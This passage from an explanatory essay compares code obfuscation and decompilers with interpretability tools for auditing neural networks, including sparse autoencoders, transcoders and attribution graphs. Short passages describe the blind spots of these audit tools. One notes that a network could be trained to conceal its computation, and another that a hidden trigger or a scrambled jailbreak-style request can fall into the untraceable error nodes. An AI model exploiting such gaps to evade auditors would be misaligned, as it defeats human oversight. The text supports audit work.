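One sensible practice is to show how reliable each label is, so that readers know which ones to check. Scores for this already exist, but a single score is a poor guide. Huang and colleagues tested 300 labels with original scores of at least 0.8 and found a correlation of −0.1 between score and accuracy. The score may still separate very bad labels from decent ones, since the test left out labels with lower scores. A better display would give the range of scores over several random draws, next to the score of a label borrowed from another feature. Van der Ben and colleagues, and Chen, tested the scores, but not whether seeing the scores helps people read a network more accurately.

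Another practice is to leave a label blank when the evidence for it is weak. Avidan and Feitelson's experiment tested this indirectly in code. Developers who started without meaningful names avoided the mistakes on two methods but took several minutes longer on each of three others. Leaving a label blank is therefore worthwhile only when the label is likely to mislead. Features with blank labels should also stay visible in the list, because a keyword search will never find them.

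The preference for parameter names suggests labelling a component's inputs and outputs before its internal steps. The evidence from code is direct but limited to Avidan and Feitelson's nine developers. The closest test in neural networks is by Liu and colleagues, who used both kinds of label to choose features for steering (changing a feature's activation to influence what a model writes). Their selection did 23% better than using every feature, on a measure that combines the quality of the results with the number of features kept. This supports having both kinds of label but does not show which to write first.

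Auditors can also look at a feature's examples before they read its label. The developers who read `replaceChars` without its names had to work out for themselves what the method did, and none of them made the mistake that the names encouraged. Reverse engineers do something similar when they name variables themselves, a habit associated with better understanding. Looking at examples first takes too long for thousands of features, but an auditor could do it for the few that a conclusion depends on, using examples from all levels of activation.

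## Obfuscated code and tangled representations

Even a carefully written label implies that the thing it describes has one job, but units in a network often have several because superposition makes features share them. Programs can be just as tangled, usually on purpose. Software companies obfuscate their products, rewriting them to be harder to understand without changing what they do, so that customers can't easily copy them or cheat. Researchers have measured how much various kinds of obfuscation slow readers down, and some of these kinds resemble what training does to a network.

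### Making a short function hard to read

This Python function adds up the prices in a list that are below a limit.

```
def total_below(prices, limit):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price < limit:
            total += price
    return total
```

The simplest method, renaming, replaces every name with a meaningless one, much as stripping a binary does.

```
def f(a, b):
    c = 0
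    for d in a:
        if d < b:
            c += d
    return c
```

A reader can still see the loop, the condition and the running total, but nothing in the code indicates that the numbers are prices. An obfuscator can also choose misleading names. If the function were named `count_late(trains, platform)`, a reader who trusted the name would expect it to count trains, when it adds up numbers.

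Control-flow flattening hides the order of a function's steps without changing any names. It cuts the function into blocks, puts them all inside one loop, and uses a variable to decide which block runs next.

```
def total_below(prices, limit):
    step = 3
    while step != 0:
        if step == 1:
            total += prices[i]
            step = 4
        elif step == 2:
            step = 1 if prices[i] < limit else 4
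        elif step == 3:
            total, i = 0, 0
            step = 5
        elif step == 4:
            i += 1
            step = 5
        elif step == 5:
            step = 2 if i < len(prices) else 0
    return total
```

If the first price is below the limit, `step` takes the values 3, 5, 2, 1, 4 and then 5 again. The reader has to trace these values to see that the blocks form an ordinary loop.

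Another way to obscure the control flow is to add opaque predicates, which are conditions that always have the same result, though this is hard to tell from the code. For example, *n* × (*n* + 1) is even for every whole number *n*, so a program can test whether this product is odd and put fake code in the branch that never runs.

Obfuscation can also affect the data. Viticchié, Regano and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*, describe a method that packs several variables into one. The values 3 and 5, for instance, become

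3 + 5 × 2³² = 21,474,836,483

and the program extracts whichever value it needs at each point. The reader sees the same large number used everywhere and has to work out which part of it matters on each line.

A determined reader can eventually understand obfuscated code. Regano, Canavese and colleagues (2025) explain in *Empirical Assessment of the Code Comprehension Effort Needed to Attack Programs* that the aim is to delay attackers until the work is no longer worthwhile or a new version of the program makes them start again. Auditors of AI models work under similar time limits.

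### Fifty students and twenty functions

Nguyen and colleagues, whose students mistook a three-number sequence for the Fibonacci numbers, tested how much each kind of obfuscation hurts comprehension. They took ten Python and ten JavaScript functions of fewer than 15 lines and made five versions of each. Fifty computer science undergraduates each had 75 minutes to answer 12 questions, for 600 answers in all. Each question showed a function and an input and asked for the output. Students could use pencil and paper but could not run the code. No student saw two versions of the same function.

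| Version | Correct, Python | Correct, JavaScript | Correct, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original variable names and structure | 37.5% | 43.3% | 40.5% |
| Meaningless names | 52.5% | 21.3% | 38.7% |
| Misleading names | 50.0% | 26.2% | 38.0% |
| Changed control flow | 42.6% | 25.8% | 34.1% |
| Meaningless names and changed control flow | 48.2% | 15.9% | 31.1% |

Averaged over both languages, renaming lowered scores by about 2 points, changing control flow by about 6, and doing both by about 9. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that people cope better with lost names than with altered structure.

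The evidence for this is weak. The paper reports no significance tests for the differences between versions. If we treat all the answers as independent, the drop from 40.5% to 31.1% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it could be due to chance. The students also got most of the plain functions wrong, which left limited room for obfuscation to lower their scores. Even the plain version called every function `myFunct`, so it lacked the name that programmers find most informative. The experiment therefore probably understates how much renaming hurts comprehension.

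The averages also combine two very different patterns. In JavaScript, the combined obfuscation lowered scores by 27 points, with a margin of error of about 15, so that drop is probably real. Renaming alone lowered them by 22 points, slightly more than changing the control flow did, although one of the paper's summaries reverses that order. In Python, students did better on every obfuscated version than on the original. The largest gain, 15 points from meaningless names, is within its margin of error of about 17.

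Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged students to guess. In one function, students who saw those names found the right words but missed that the function returned them as a list. Meaningless names seem to have made other students check the code. But the functions and obfuscation tools also differed between the two languages, and either difference could explain the gap. Some of the difficulty also had little to do with control flow, since some of the obfuscated code wrote numbers in hexadecimal (base 16) and confused students gave answers such as "0x1".

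Students took 140 seconds on average to answer a question about plain code and roughly a minute longer for every kind of obfuscated code. When the control flow had been changed, slower answers were right more often than faster ones, by 15 percentage points, but the very slowest answers were mostly wrong, probably because those students were lost.

In most versions, students who got the answer right tended to be quicker than those who got it wrong, but when the names were misleading, they were slower. Students who believed the names could answer quickly and be wrong, while checking what each variable did took more time.

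Accuracy also seemed to depend on the length of the function. It fell most steeply with length when the control flow had changed, but rose with length when the names were meaningless, perhaps because longer functions contain more structure to reason from. If this held for larger systems, disturbed structure would be a worse problem in a network than meaningless names. But the functions tested had fewer than 15 lines, which makes them a poor basis for that prediction.

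### Attacks on larger programs

An earlier paper, *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency of source code obfuscation* (Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues, 2013), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about names. In its experiments, 74 students attacked a car-racing game and a chat program, each with a little over 1,000 lines of decompiled Java. The students first answered two questions about the code, such as where the game counts laps, and then made two changes, such as giving the car unlimited fuel. Unlike Nguyen and colleagues' students, they could run the programs and use a debugger.

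Three of the five experiments compared obfuscated code with plain code.

| Obfuscation and students | Minutes per correct answer, plain → obfuscated | Successful changes, plain → obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming, 10 master's students | 7.4 → 19.0 | 15 of 18 → 8 of 20 |
| Renaming, 22 doctoral students | 4.8 → 12.5 | 33 of 38 → 24 of 40 |
| Opaque predicates, 16 master's students | 4.2 → 5.2 | 21 of 32 → 22 of 28 |

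Renaming clearly made both kinds of task harder. Opaque predicates roughly tripled the length of the programs, but their only significant effect was that successful changes took 8.6 minutes instead of 5.6. The other two experiments compared the methods directly. Bachelor's students took 33 minutes to reach a correct answer with renamed code and 18 with opaque predicates, while a group of master's students showed no significant difference.

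The students' comments help explain this. With the names gone, they had trouble finding the relevant code, but once they found it, few had difficulty understanding or changing it. Opaque predicates did not hide the relevant code, and running a program shows which branches it never takes.

So the two studies may not conflict. Nguyen and colleagues gave their students the right function and asked them to trace it, which depends on control flow. Ceccato and colleagues' students had to search a whole program, where names help readers find the relevant code. The studies also used different kinds of control-flow obfuscation, and flattening may be harder to read than opaque predicates.

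Language models show a similar split. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to summarise a program for the game Minesweeper. It recognised the game when the program had its original names, but once they were removed, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned Minesweeper. Across a collection of such programs, removing the names lowered the average score of its summaries from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. Scores fell only from 73.4 to 70.1 on solutions to programming contests, which follow well-known methods and already have short names.

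Ceccato and colleagues' tasks are closer to an audit, because an auditor has to find the relevant part of a model before tracing anything. Their results suggest that missing names hinder an auditor more than the 2-point drop implies.

### How much experience helps

*Programming Experience Might Not Help in Comprehending Obfuscated Source Code Efficiently* (Hänsch, Schankin and colleagues, 2018) partly repeated these experiments with 66 students. Experienced programmers generally understood the code better than inexperienced ones, but obfuscation narrowed the gap considerably. This makes sense if experience helps largely by letting programmers recognise familiar names and patterns, which obfuscation removes.

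Ceccato and colleagues did not find this effect. In their experiments, more experienced students did better by a similar amount whether or not the code was obfuscated. But their groups were small, and experience varied mostly between universities. They did find that practice in the first session made students faster at understanding plain code in the second, but hardly helped with obfuscated code.

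Hänsch and colleagues also found that some obfuscation significantly hindered readers even when they had tools that could undo it. A tool that untangles a system may therefore help less than its technical performance suggests, because people still have to notice that they need it and use it well.

### People and language models on the same code

In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) gave the twenty functions from the study of 50 students to seven language models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. They ran each model with 21 prompts. The table compares the two best models with the students.

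| Version | Students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5% | 63.8% | 45.0% |
| Meaningless names | 38.7% | 64.2% | 44.0% |
| Misleading names | 38.0% | 51.8% | 34.2% |
| Changed control flow | 34.1% | 57.0% | 37.6% |
| Meaningless names and changed control flow | 31.1% | 56.2% | 33.0% |

Removing the names barely changed these two models' scores, but misleading names lowered each model's score by 11 or 12 points, compared with about 2 for the students. The most experienced students did better with misleading names (56%) than with the original ones (40%), which no model did. Only a few students were in that group, so the reversal may not be reliable.

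The tasks that students found hard also tended to be hard for the four models trained to reason step by step before answering, with rank correlations between 0.30 and 0.47 with the students' accuracy. For the other three models, the correlation was close to zero. Low accuracy alone does not explain the near-zero correlations, because the model with the highest correlation got only about 4% of its answers right. Le and colleagues also found that models did worse on flattened Python functions with more blocks, although the correlation was weak (about −0.2).

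All seven models are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current model can do. The correlations are more useful because they suggest that some of the difficulty comes from the code itself, regardless of who reads it. If so, giving a tangled system to a machine won't remove all of the difficulty.

### Why a network packs its features together

An ordinary network becomes tangled without anyone intending it, because it has more features to represent than it has room for. A layer with *d* units can keep *d* features completely separate by giving each one a direction at right angles to all the others. To store more, it has to let some directions overlap.

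For two directions of length 1, the overlap is the dot product, which multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. It is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. When there are many dimensions, even directions picked at random barely overlap. To see why, rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis. The overlap is then just the first entry of the second direction. The squares of that direction's *d* entries add up to 1, and no entry tends to be larger than the rest, so the average square is 1/*d*. The typical overlap is therefore

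1 ÷ √*d*

or about 0.03 when *d* is 1,000. Large overlaps are rare. Ten thousand random directions in 1,000 dimensions form about 50 million pairs, yet the chance that even one pair overlaps by more than 0.2 is only about 1%. A layer of 1,000 units therefore has room for 10,000 nearly separate features.

The catch is that small overlaps add up. Suppose the network needs to read one feature while *k* others are active with strength 1. Each of them changes the reading by about 0.03, some upwards and some downwards, so their combined effect is typically

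√(*k* ÷ *d*)

With 20 other active features, the interference is 0.14, which is easy to distinguish from a feature with strength 1. With 1,000, the interference is also 1, and the network can no longer detect the feature. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely active, as Elhage and colleagues found in small networks.

A single unit can show the same trade-off. Suppose it stores two features with strengths *x*₁ and *x*₂ in opposite directions, so that its activation is

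*h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂

Later layers can treat a positive *h* as the first feature and a negative *h* as the second. This works when only one is present. If both are present with strength 1, *h* is 0 and the network misses both. When the features occur independently, this happens in only about one in 200 of the inputs that contain either feature if each appears in 1% of all inputs, and in one in three if each appears in half.

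The unit is efficient for the network but hard to interpret, because a label based on its highest activations would describe only the first feature.

### Lost names, broken structure or merged variables

Like the variables in renamed code, the parts of a network have no meaningful names. But renaming a variable doesn't change what it holds. In the renamed function above, `c` is still a running total, and a reader who works this out can give it a better name and use that name everywhere. A unit in superposition has no single meaning, so a better name can't solve the problem.

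Flattened control flow is not a close match either, because a network normally runs its layers in a fixed order that the architecture shows. Opaque predicates are somewhat closer. Weights that arise from interference look like connections in a circuit but serve no purpose, much as the fake branches that opaque predicates create look like part of a program. Unlike those branches, which never run, interference has small effects all the time.

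The obfuscation method most like tangled representations packs several variables into one number, which the reader has to separate before naming any of them. Viticchié and colleagues tested this method on 15 students, each of whom attacked one plain and one obfuscated lottery program. With obfuscation, the average time to find a hidden winning sequence in the first program rose from 6.5 minutes to 56, and the average time to make the second program draw only low numbers rose from 30 minutes to 95. Fewer students succeeded with the obfuscated versions, 6 of 14 compared with 9 of 13, but this difference was not significant. On a measure that combines success with speed, performance with the obfuscated versions fell to about a sixth of its level with the plain ones.

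If tangled networks affect readers the way obfuscated code does, superposition should slow auditors down a great deal without making their task impossible. Auditors with only a few days may still be unable to finish. The students also used the debugger more and spent more of their time running the programs, which suggests that reading weights alone is a poor way to study a tangled network. It also makes sense to separate features before labelling them, as tools such as sparse autoencoders are designed to do.

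These predictions rest on one small experiment, and superposition is probably harder to undo than merged variables. In the lottery programs, each value had a fixed place inside the larger number, so a student who found it could recover the value exactly. In a network, the reader doesn't know in advance which directions represent values, there may be thousands of them, and the recovered values are only approximate. On the other hand, ordinary training isn't designed to defeat readers, as obfuscation is. But someone could train a network to conceal what it computes, so an auditor could not assume that tangled representations were accidental.

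## Decompilers and their counterparts for networks

The students who attacked the lottery programs had to separate the merged variables themselves. In ordinary work, reverse engineers leave as much of this as they can to software, which may analyse a large binary for hours before anyone reads it. In a comment under Nanda's notes on the call with Yona, the reverse engineer Florian Magin argued that people can reverse engineer binaries by hand only because decades of research and engineering have automated so much of the process. Magin works on such automation and admitted to some bias, but thought that interpretability researchers had more to learn from automated reverse engineering than from manual work.

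Neural networks now have tools, such as sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, that, like a decompiler, produce a readable approximation of something exact but unreadable. Their value depends on how much people learn from the output and how well they can anticipate its errors.

### From machine code to pseudo-code

Decompilers date back to the 1960s, and most modern ones follow a design from the 1990s that works in stages, according to *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026), a review of 66 studies. The first stage, disassembly, turns the file's bytes into processor instructions. The tool then groups the instructions into basic blocks and builds a control-flow graph, a map of which block can follow which. Intel-type processors have more than 600 instructions, so the tool also translates them into a simpler internal language.

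Next, data-flow analysis follows each value through the program. A single instruction can do very little, so compilers break long expressions into short steps, and the decompiler has to put them back together. An example in Yakdan (2018), in *A Human-Centric Approach For Binary Code Decompilation*, works like this:

```
x = z + 1
y = z + 3
w = y - x
```

The decompiler substitutes the first two lines into the third, which gives `(z + 3) - (z + 1)`, and simplifies this to 2. If nothing else uses `x` and `y`, it deletes their lines, and the reader sees only `w = 2`.

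Type recovery starts from the few places where a type is certain. For example, the library function `strlen` measures the length of a piece of text, so whatever the program passes to it must point to text. If the program copied that value from another variable, the other variable must point to text too.

The tool also compares functions with stored signatures of common library functions and restores the name when one matches. Magin's example was a complicated-looking block of instructions that turns out to be `strcpy`, which copies a string. Once the tool has replaced the block with that name, nobody needs to read the instructions. Magin suggested that induction heads might be an early example of such a pattern in networks, but warned that the parts of a network may not be as separate as compiled functions usually are.

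Finally, the decompiler turns the control-flow graph into loops and conditions. Most decompilers look for known shapes in the graph. Where no shape fits, they write a `goto`, which sends the reader to another line. Hex-Rays, the leading commercial decompiler, produced 1,571 `goto`s for one sample of the Zeus malware. Yakdan's decompiler, DREAM, doesn't rely on a list of shapes and produces no `goto`s.

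The result is pseudo-code, which looks like C but may not compile. Each stage relies on the ones before it, so early mistakes cause later ones. For example, if the tool doesn't detect that a function receives a value through a particular register (a storage slot in the processor), it treats the line that sets the register as useless and deletes it. The reader then sees a call with an argument missing, as in the decompiled `xmlFreeEntity`.

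### DREAM++ and the readability of malware

Yakdan, Dechand and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Johnny To Analyze Malware*, tested whether more readable output helps people understand more. They built DREAM++ by adding a last stage to DREAM that simplifies expressions and control flow and names some variables after how the code uses them.

One example comes from Simda, malware that makes up website names by alternating between consonants and vowels. DREAM++ writes the test for which to use as `i % 2 == 0`, which checks whether the position in the name is even. Hex-Rays spreads the same test over several lines, starting with `(&v23 + v14 + v16) & 0x80000001`.

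Twenty-one students and nine professional malware analysts each worked on six functions from real malware, two with each decompiler. Independent analysts had supplied the functions, so the researchers could not pick ones that suited DREAM++. Participants answered questions about what each function did, and a score above 70% counted as solving the task.

| | Students: average score | Students: tasks solved | Professionals: average score | Professionals: tasks solved |
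|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM++ | 70% | 30 of 42 | 85% | 15 of 18 |
| DREAM | 51% | 16 of 42 | 79% | 15 of 18 |
| Hex-Rays | 38% | 11 of 42 | 61% | 9 of 18 |

The comparison between DREAM and DREAM++ is the most informative, because the two share every stage except the last. Students solved nearly twice as many tasks with DREAM++, which presents the same recovered program in a more readable form. Both of DREAM++'s leads were statistically significant among the students, but not among the nine professionals. The graders could tell which decompiler a participant had used, because participants quoted variable names in their answers. The people running the study had also built DREAM++.

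Professionals coped with Hex-Rays much better than students did, and Yakdan suggests that the professionals were used to it. *ALT4Decompile*, a 2025 paper on a decompiler that uses a language model, reports a similar pattern. Twelve people rated the output of several decompilers. The least experienced benefited most from the new one, while professionals gave it lower ratings. Few people have much experience of reading networks, so most auditors are probably closer to the students.

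*dewolf* (2022) reports surveys in which users accepted changes to a program's structure that made the decompiled code easier to read. The paper adds that the code must still do the same thing as the original program. The counterparts of decompilers for networks also change the structure, but they can't guarantee that the result behaves the same way as the original network.

### Names recovered by machine

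DREAM++ changed names and structure together, so its study can't show how much each contributed. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) says that the readability of decompiled code depends largely on its names. It cites VarBERT, a tool reported to predict up to 84.15% of variable names exactly as the programmer wrote them. That percentage measures agreement with the source rather than what a reader understands.

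In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues directly measured how well people understood decompiled code. Forty people with reverse-engineering experience, most of them students, answered eight questions about four decompiled functions. For each function, each participant saw either plain Hex-Rays output or the same output with names and types guessed by DIRTY, a machine-learning tool.

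The guessed names made no statistically significant difference to accuracy or speed. With them, the odds of a right answer were about 0.93 times as high (95% confidence interval roughly 0.6 to 1.45), and answers took 26 seconds longer on average (interval from 7 seconds shorter to 59 seconds longer). These results rule out a very large benefit but not a moderate one.

The averages also hide differences between functions. More people answered correctly with DIRTY's names on a function that joins two file paths. But on one that looks up an item in an array, people who answered one of the questions correctly took over three and a half minutes longer with DIRTY's names. In that function, DIRTY had called a variable `ret`, short for "return value", although the function never returned it.

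The clearest failure involved a function that visits every node of a tree. One of its arguments was a function to run at each node, and another held extra information. DIRTY chose sensible names for both but swapped them. Almost everyone who saw the plain output matched the arguments correctly, while nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's names did not. The mistake was visible in the code, where one line called the supposed data as a function, and people who checked that line got the answer right. Across all the questions, participants who answered wrongly had trusted DIRTY's types more than those who answered correctly.

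Participants still strongly preferred DIRTY's names. For types, they tended to do slightly better when they rated the types as less helpful. Similarity to the original names did not predict better understanding either, so both similarity and people's preferences are poor tests of a decompiler. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) avoids the expense of human studies by having three language models judge how readable decompiled code is. This makes it easier to compare many tools, but agreement among three models does not show that people would understand the code better.

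### Decompiling by hand

A decompiler's output can also serve as a draft for a person to correct. In *Decomperson* (Burk, Pagani and colleagues, 2022), the goal was "perfect decompilation", meaning source code that compiles to exactly the same instructions as the original. The researchers ran a 24-hour competition with 23 small programs in five languages. Contestants edited source code and could press a button to see, within about two seconds, how their compiled version differed from the target, instruction by instruction.

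Of the 188 people who submitted code, 91 decompiled at least one program perfectly, and only one program went unsolved. Contestants worked in small steps, changing an average of about five lines between submissions. Of the classifiable edits, 82% affected only one function. Each submission was in effect a guess about the original code, and the comparison confirmed or contradicted that guess.

Contestants could paste in a decompiler's output, but this rarely led to a perfect result. About 20% of attempts at C functions included code that clearly resembled a tool's output, and 6% ended in a perfect match that still resembled it. No perfect solution in the other languages resembled a tool's output. Yet 80% of those who answered a survey afterwards had often used decompilers while working on the programs. They seem to have found them more useful for understanding a program than for producing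 the finished translation.

Most of the successful contestants in the competition passed all the tests of a program's behaviour before they matched its instructions exactly. On average, they spent 60% of their time getting the behaviour right and 40% matching the instructions. A program that behaves identically is good enough for most purposes, but passing the tests doesn't prove identical behaviour, because tests cover only some inputs.

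### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition by describing a layer's activations with a much longer list of numbers, of which only a few are active at once. For activations *x*, it computes

*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each entry of *f* is the strength of one candidate feature. It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, each multiplied by its strength:

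*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*

Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *c* and the directions to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term measures how much the rebuilt activations differ from the originals. The second penalizes every active feature, and the constant λ sets the size of the penalty. The directions must have a fixed length, usually 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

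The price causes a predictable error. Suppose a feature is present with strength *s* and overlaps with no other. The autoencoder has to choose the *f* that minimises (*s* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is

*f* = *s* − λ/2

or zero if that number is negative. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 3 appears as 2.5, and one of strength 0.4 disappears. A reader who knows this can allow for strengths that are too low, but can't recover a feature that is missing. Researchers have designed other penalties that reduce this shrinkage.

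A sparse autoencoder does roughly what a decompiler does when it recovers variables. The autoencoder's output is a hypothesis about what a layer contains, but not about how the layer computed it.

### Transcoders and replacement models

Each layer of a language model has attention heads and an MLP, which processes each position in the text separately. A transcoder learns to imitate the MLP's computation, producing the same output from the same input with only a few active features. Researchers can then follow features from one layer to the next without going through the MLP's neurons, which are hard to interpret.

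Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a version called a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. The output of layer 3, for example, becomes

*ŷ*₃ = *D*₁₃*a*₁ + *D*₂₃*a*₂ + *D*₃₃*a*₃

where *a*₁ holds the strengths of the features in layer 1, and *D*₁₃ contains the directions that those features add to layer 3. The loss again combines the error in the outputs with a charge for active features. For a feature with strength *a* and output directions of total length *d*, the charge is

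λ tanh(*k* × *d* × *a*)

where *k* is another constant. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a very active feature costs hardly more than a moderately active one. This should reduce the shrinkage described above.

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". Ameisen and colleagues built one with 10 million features for an 18-layer language model and one with 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, 88 features were active at each token in the smaller replacement and 235 in the larger. The smaller one predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The researchers left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. Still, a decompiled program that behaved differently from the original half the time would be of little use by itself.

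Training a transcoder also takes a lot of computation and must be repeated for each new model, whereas a decompiler works on any program for a processor it supports. An auditor whose model has no ready-made transcoder has to train one or use something simpler, such as the model's own neurons. Anthropic has released software that does this kind of analysis on popular models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia.

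### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how a replacement model's features combined to produce one output. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

The researchers run the original model on the prompt, then correct the replacement so that it gives exactly the same result. At every layer and position, they add an "error node" containing whatever the transcoder missed. They also fix the attention patterns at their values from the original model.

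The graph's other nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. The connection from one feature to another has the strength

activation of the first feature × weight between the two

This resembles the attribution score described earlier, activation times gradient. But with attention fixed, it is exact within the replacement model, and a feature's total input is the sum of the connections leading to it.

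Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers keep only those that matter for the output. They ignore plus and minus signs and scale the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. They then multiply the connections along each path from a node to the output and add up the paths. If *A* is the table of scaled connections, this total influence is

*A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

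where *A*² covers paths of two steps, *A*³ paths of three, and so on. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 75% of its input from a word in the prompt and 25% from another error node. The word's influence on the output is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The other 40% comes from errors, and nobody can trace it further.

For a prompt about another acronym, Ameisen and colleagues show what happens as they remove more nodes. The completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input does not come from errors or removed nodes.

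| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person then has to interpret what remains, starting by grouping similar features. Three features in the "DAG" example respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here. The researchers tried to automate the grouping and found no method that covered every case. In the final diagram, features for each of the three words lead to features for writing that word's first letter, and these lead to features for writing "DAG".

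### How often the graphs help, and what they cost

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic estimated that understanding a graph took a few hours, even for a prompt of tens of words. If each graph takes three hours, whether or not it yields insight, a useful explanation takes about 12 hours of reading, and one person could produce three or four in a 40-hour week. These figures date from March 2025, and better tools may have reduced the time since then.

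The graphs often fail because they leave out what determines where the model attends. When Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended, it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature active on the correct option, but did not show how the model identified that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes many graphs "essentially useless".

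The graphs also show only active features, but a feature's inactivity may be what matters. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model invents an answer, it may be because these features were inactive, but a researcher has to suspect this before adding them to the graph.

Each attribution graph also covers only one prompt, so it is more like a recording of one run than like decompiled code, which describes what a program does on every input. The transcoder's weights give fixed connections between features, which should describe the replacement model in general. But some of the strongest are interference weights, which link features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues got much clearer results when they looked only at features involved in adding two-digit numbers. For example, features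 for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features for numbers ending in 5. Studying one subject at a time works for arithmetic, but it requires knowing which subject to choose.

### Decomposing weights and training sparse networks

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn to reproduce activations, so they can leave part of them unexplained. Weight decomposition divides up the network's own weights instead. In one form, it writes a layer's weights *W* as a sum of simple pieces:

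*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of the direction *v* is present in the layer's input and adds that much of the direction *u* to its output. Any matrix can be split like this in many ways, so the method looks for a split that needs only a few pieces on any given input. To test the result, researchers remove the pieces that should not matter and check that the output stays the same.

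If the pieces add up to the original weights, the decomposition leaves nothing out. It can still be wrong about which pieces matter on a particular input, but researchers can detect this by running the actual network with pieces removed. The early demonstrations in 2025 used toy networks whose mechanisms were already known, so researchers could check the answers, but these demonstrations provide little evidence about large models.

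Another option is to train a network that is easier to read from the start. If training forces most weights to be zero, each unit has only a few connections, and a person can follow them. OpenAI researchers did this with small language models in 2025 and traced circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. But sparser models were less capable.

The Breakout network that Astra wrote is extremely sparse, but Astra also followed a plan when writing it, so sparsity may not be the main reason it was readable. Training a sparse network also does not help an auditor who receives an ordinary one. It is more like persuading a company to write clearer code than like decompiling its product.

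### Errors that readers can anticipate

Decompilers make many mistakes, but reverse engineers learn what kinds to expect. Dramko and colleagues have sorted these mistakes into a taxonomy. An experienced reader who sees a missing argument or an unexplained `goto` knows to check the machine code, and Yakdan notes that malware analysts commonly do this.

Some errors of replacement models are predictable in the same way. Every attribution graph leaves out how attention patterns form. Features also tend to be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders split features even more finely. A reader who knows this will look for a group of features instead of concluding that a concept is missing.

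The unexplained remainder is less predictable. It contains concepts that the transcoder lacked the capacity to learn, and probably features so weak that including them would have raised the training loss. It is also larger on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues tried a request for password-stealing software disguised with odd capitals and scrambled letters. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. This is a serious problem for auditors, who have good reason to study strange inputs. A rare hidden trigger could easily fall into the remainder too.

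Errors also build up along a chain. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, about 80% of the important input came from features and tokens, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the prompt. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figures were 78% and 37%. The difference is probably due mostly to longer chains. On another prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. If each step keeps the same share of the influence, the totals would be

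0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40

which is close to the actual figures, although they come from different prompts.

Shorter chains can hide parts of the computation, too. On a prompt about capital cities, separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged these steps, which made its graph simpler but hid the exchange. If the features do strengthen each other in the original model, a reader couldn't discover the mistake from the simpler graph. When DIRTY swapped two names, by contrast, the code still contained evidence of the error.

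To find mistakes of this kind, researchers have to compare the replacement with the original. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both and measured the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. The differences grew considerably over later layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a feature's immediate effects than for its effects many layers later.

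Magin wanted analysis tools to let people switch easily from the tool's output to the exact code underneath, or see both side by side. In a decompiler, each line of pseudo-code corresponds to a few instructions, and anyone can look up what an instruction does. A network can also be viewed exactly, since all its weights and activations are available. But a single feature corresponds to thousands of weights, so showing them next to the feature's label would help very little.

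The comparison in *Decomperson* suggests a better design, although nobody has tested it on people who read networks. One column would show what the graph predicts if a feature is switched off, and the other would show what happens in the original model. The display would highlight large differences, as the competition's display highlighted mismatched instructions. It could also show how much of each feature's input comes from error nodes. An auditor studying the scrambled request would then see almost immediately that the graph could not explain the refusal, and could experiment on the model instead.

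## Testing a guess by running the system

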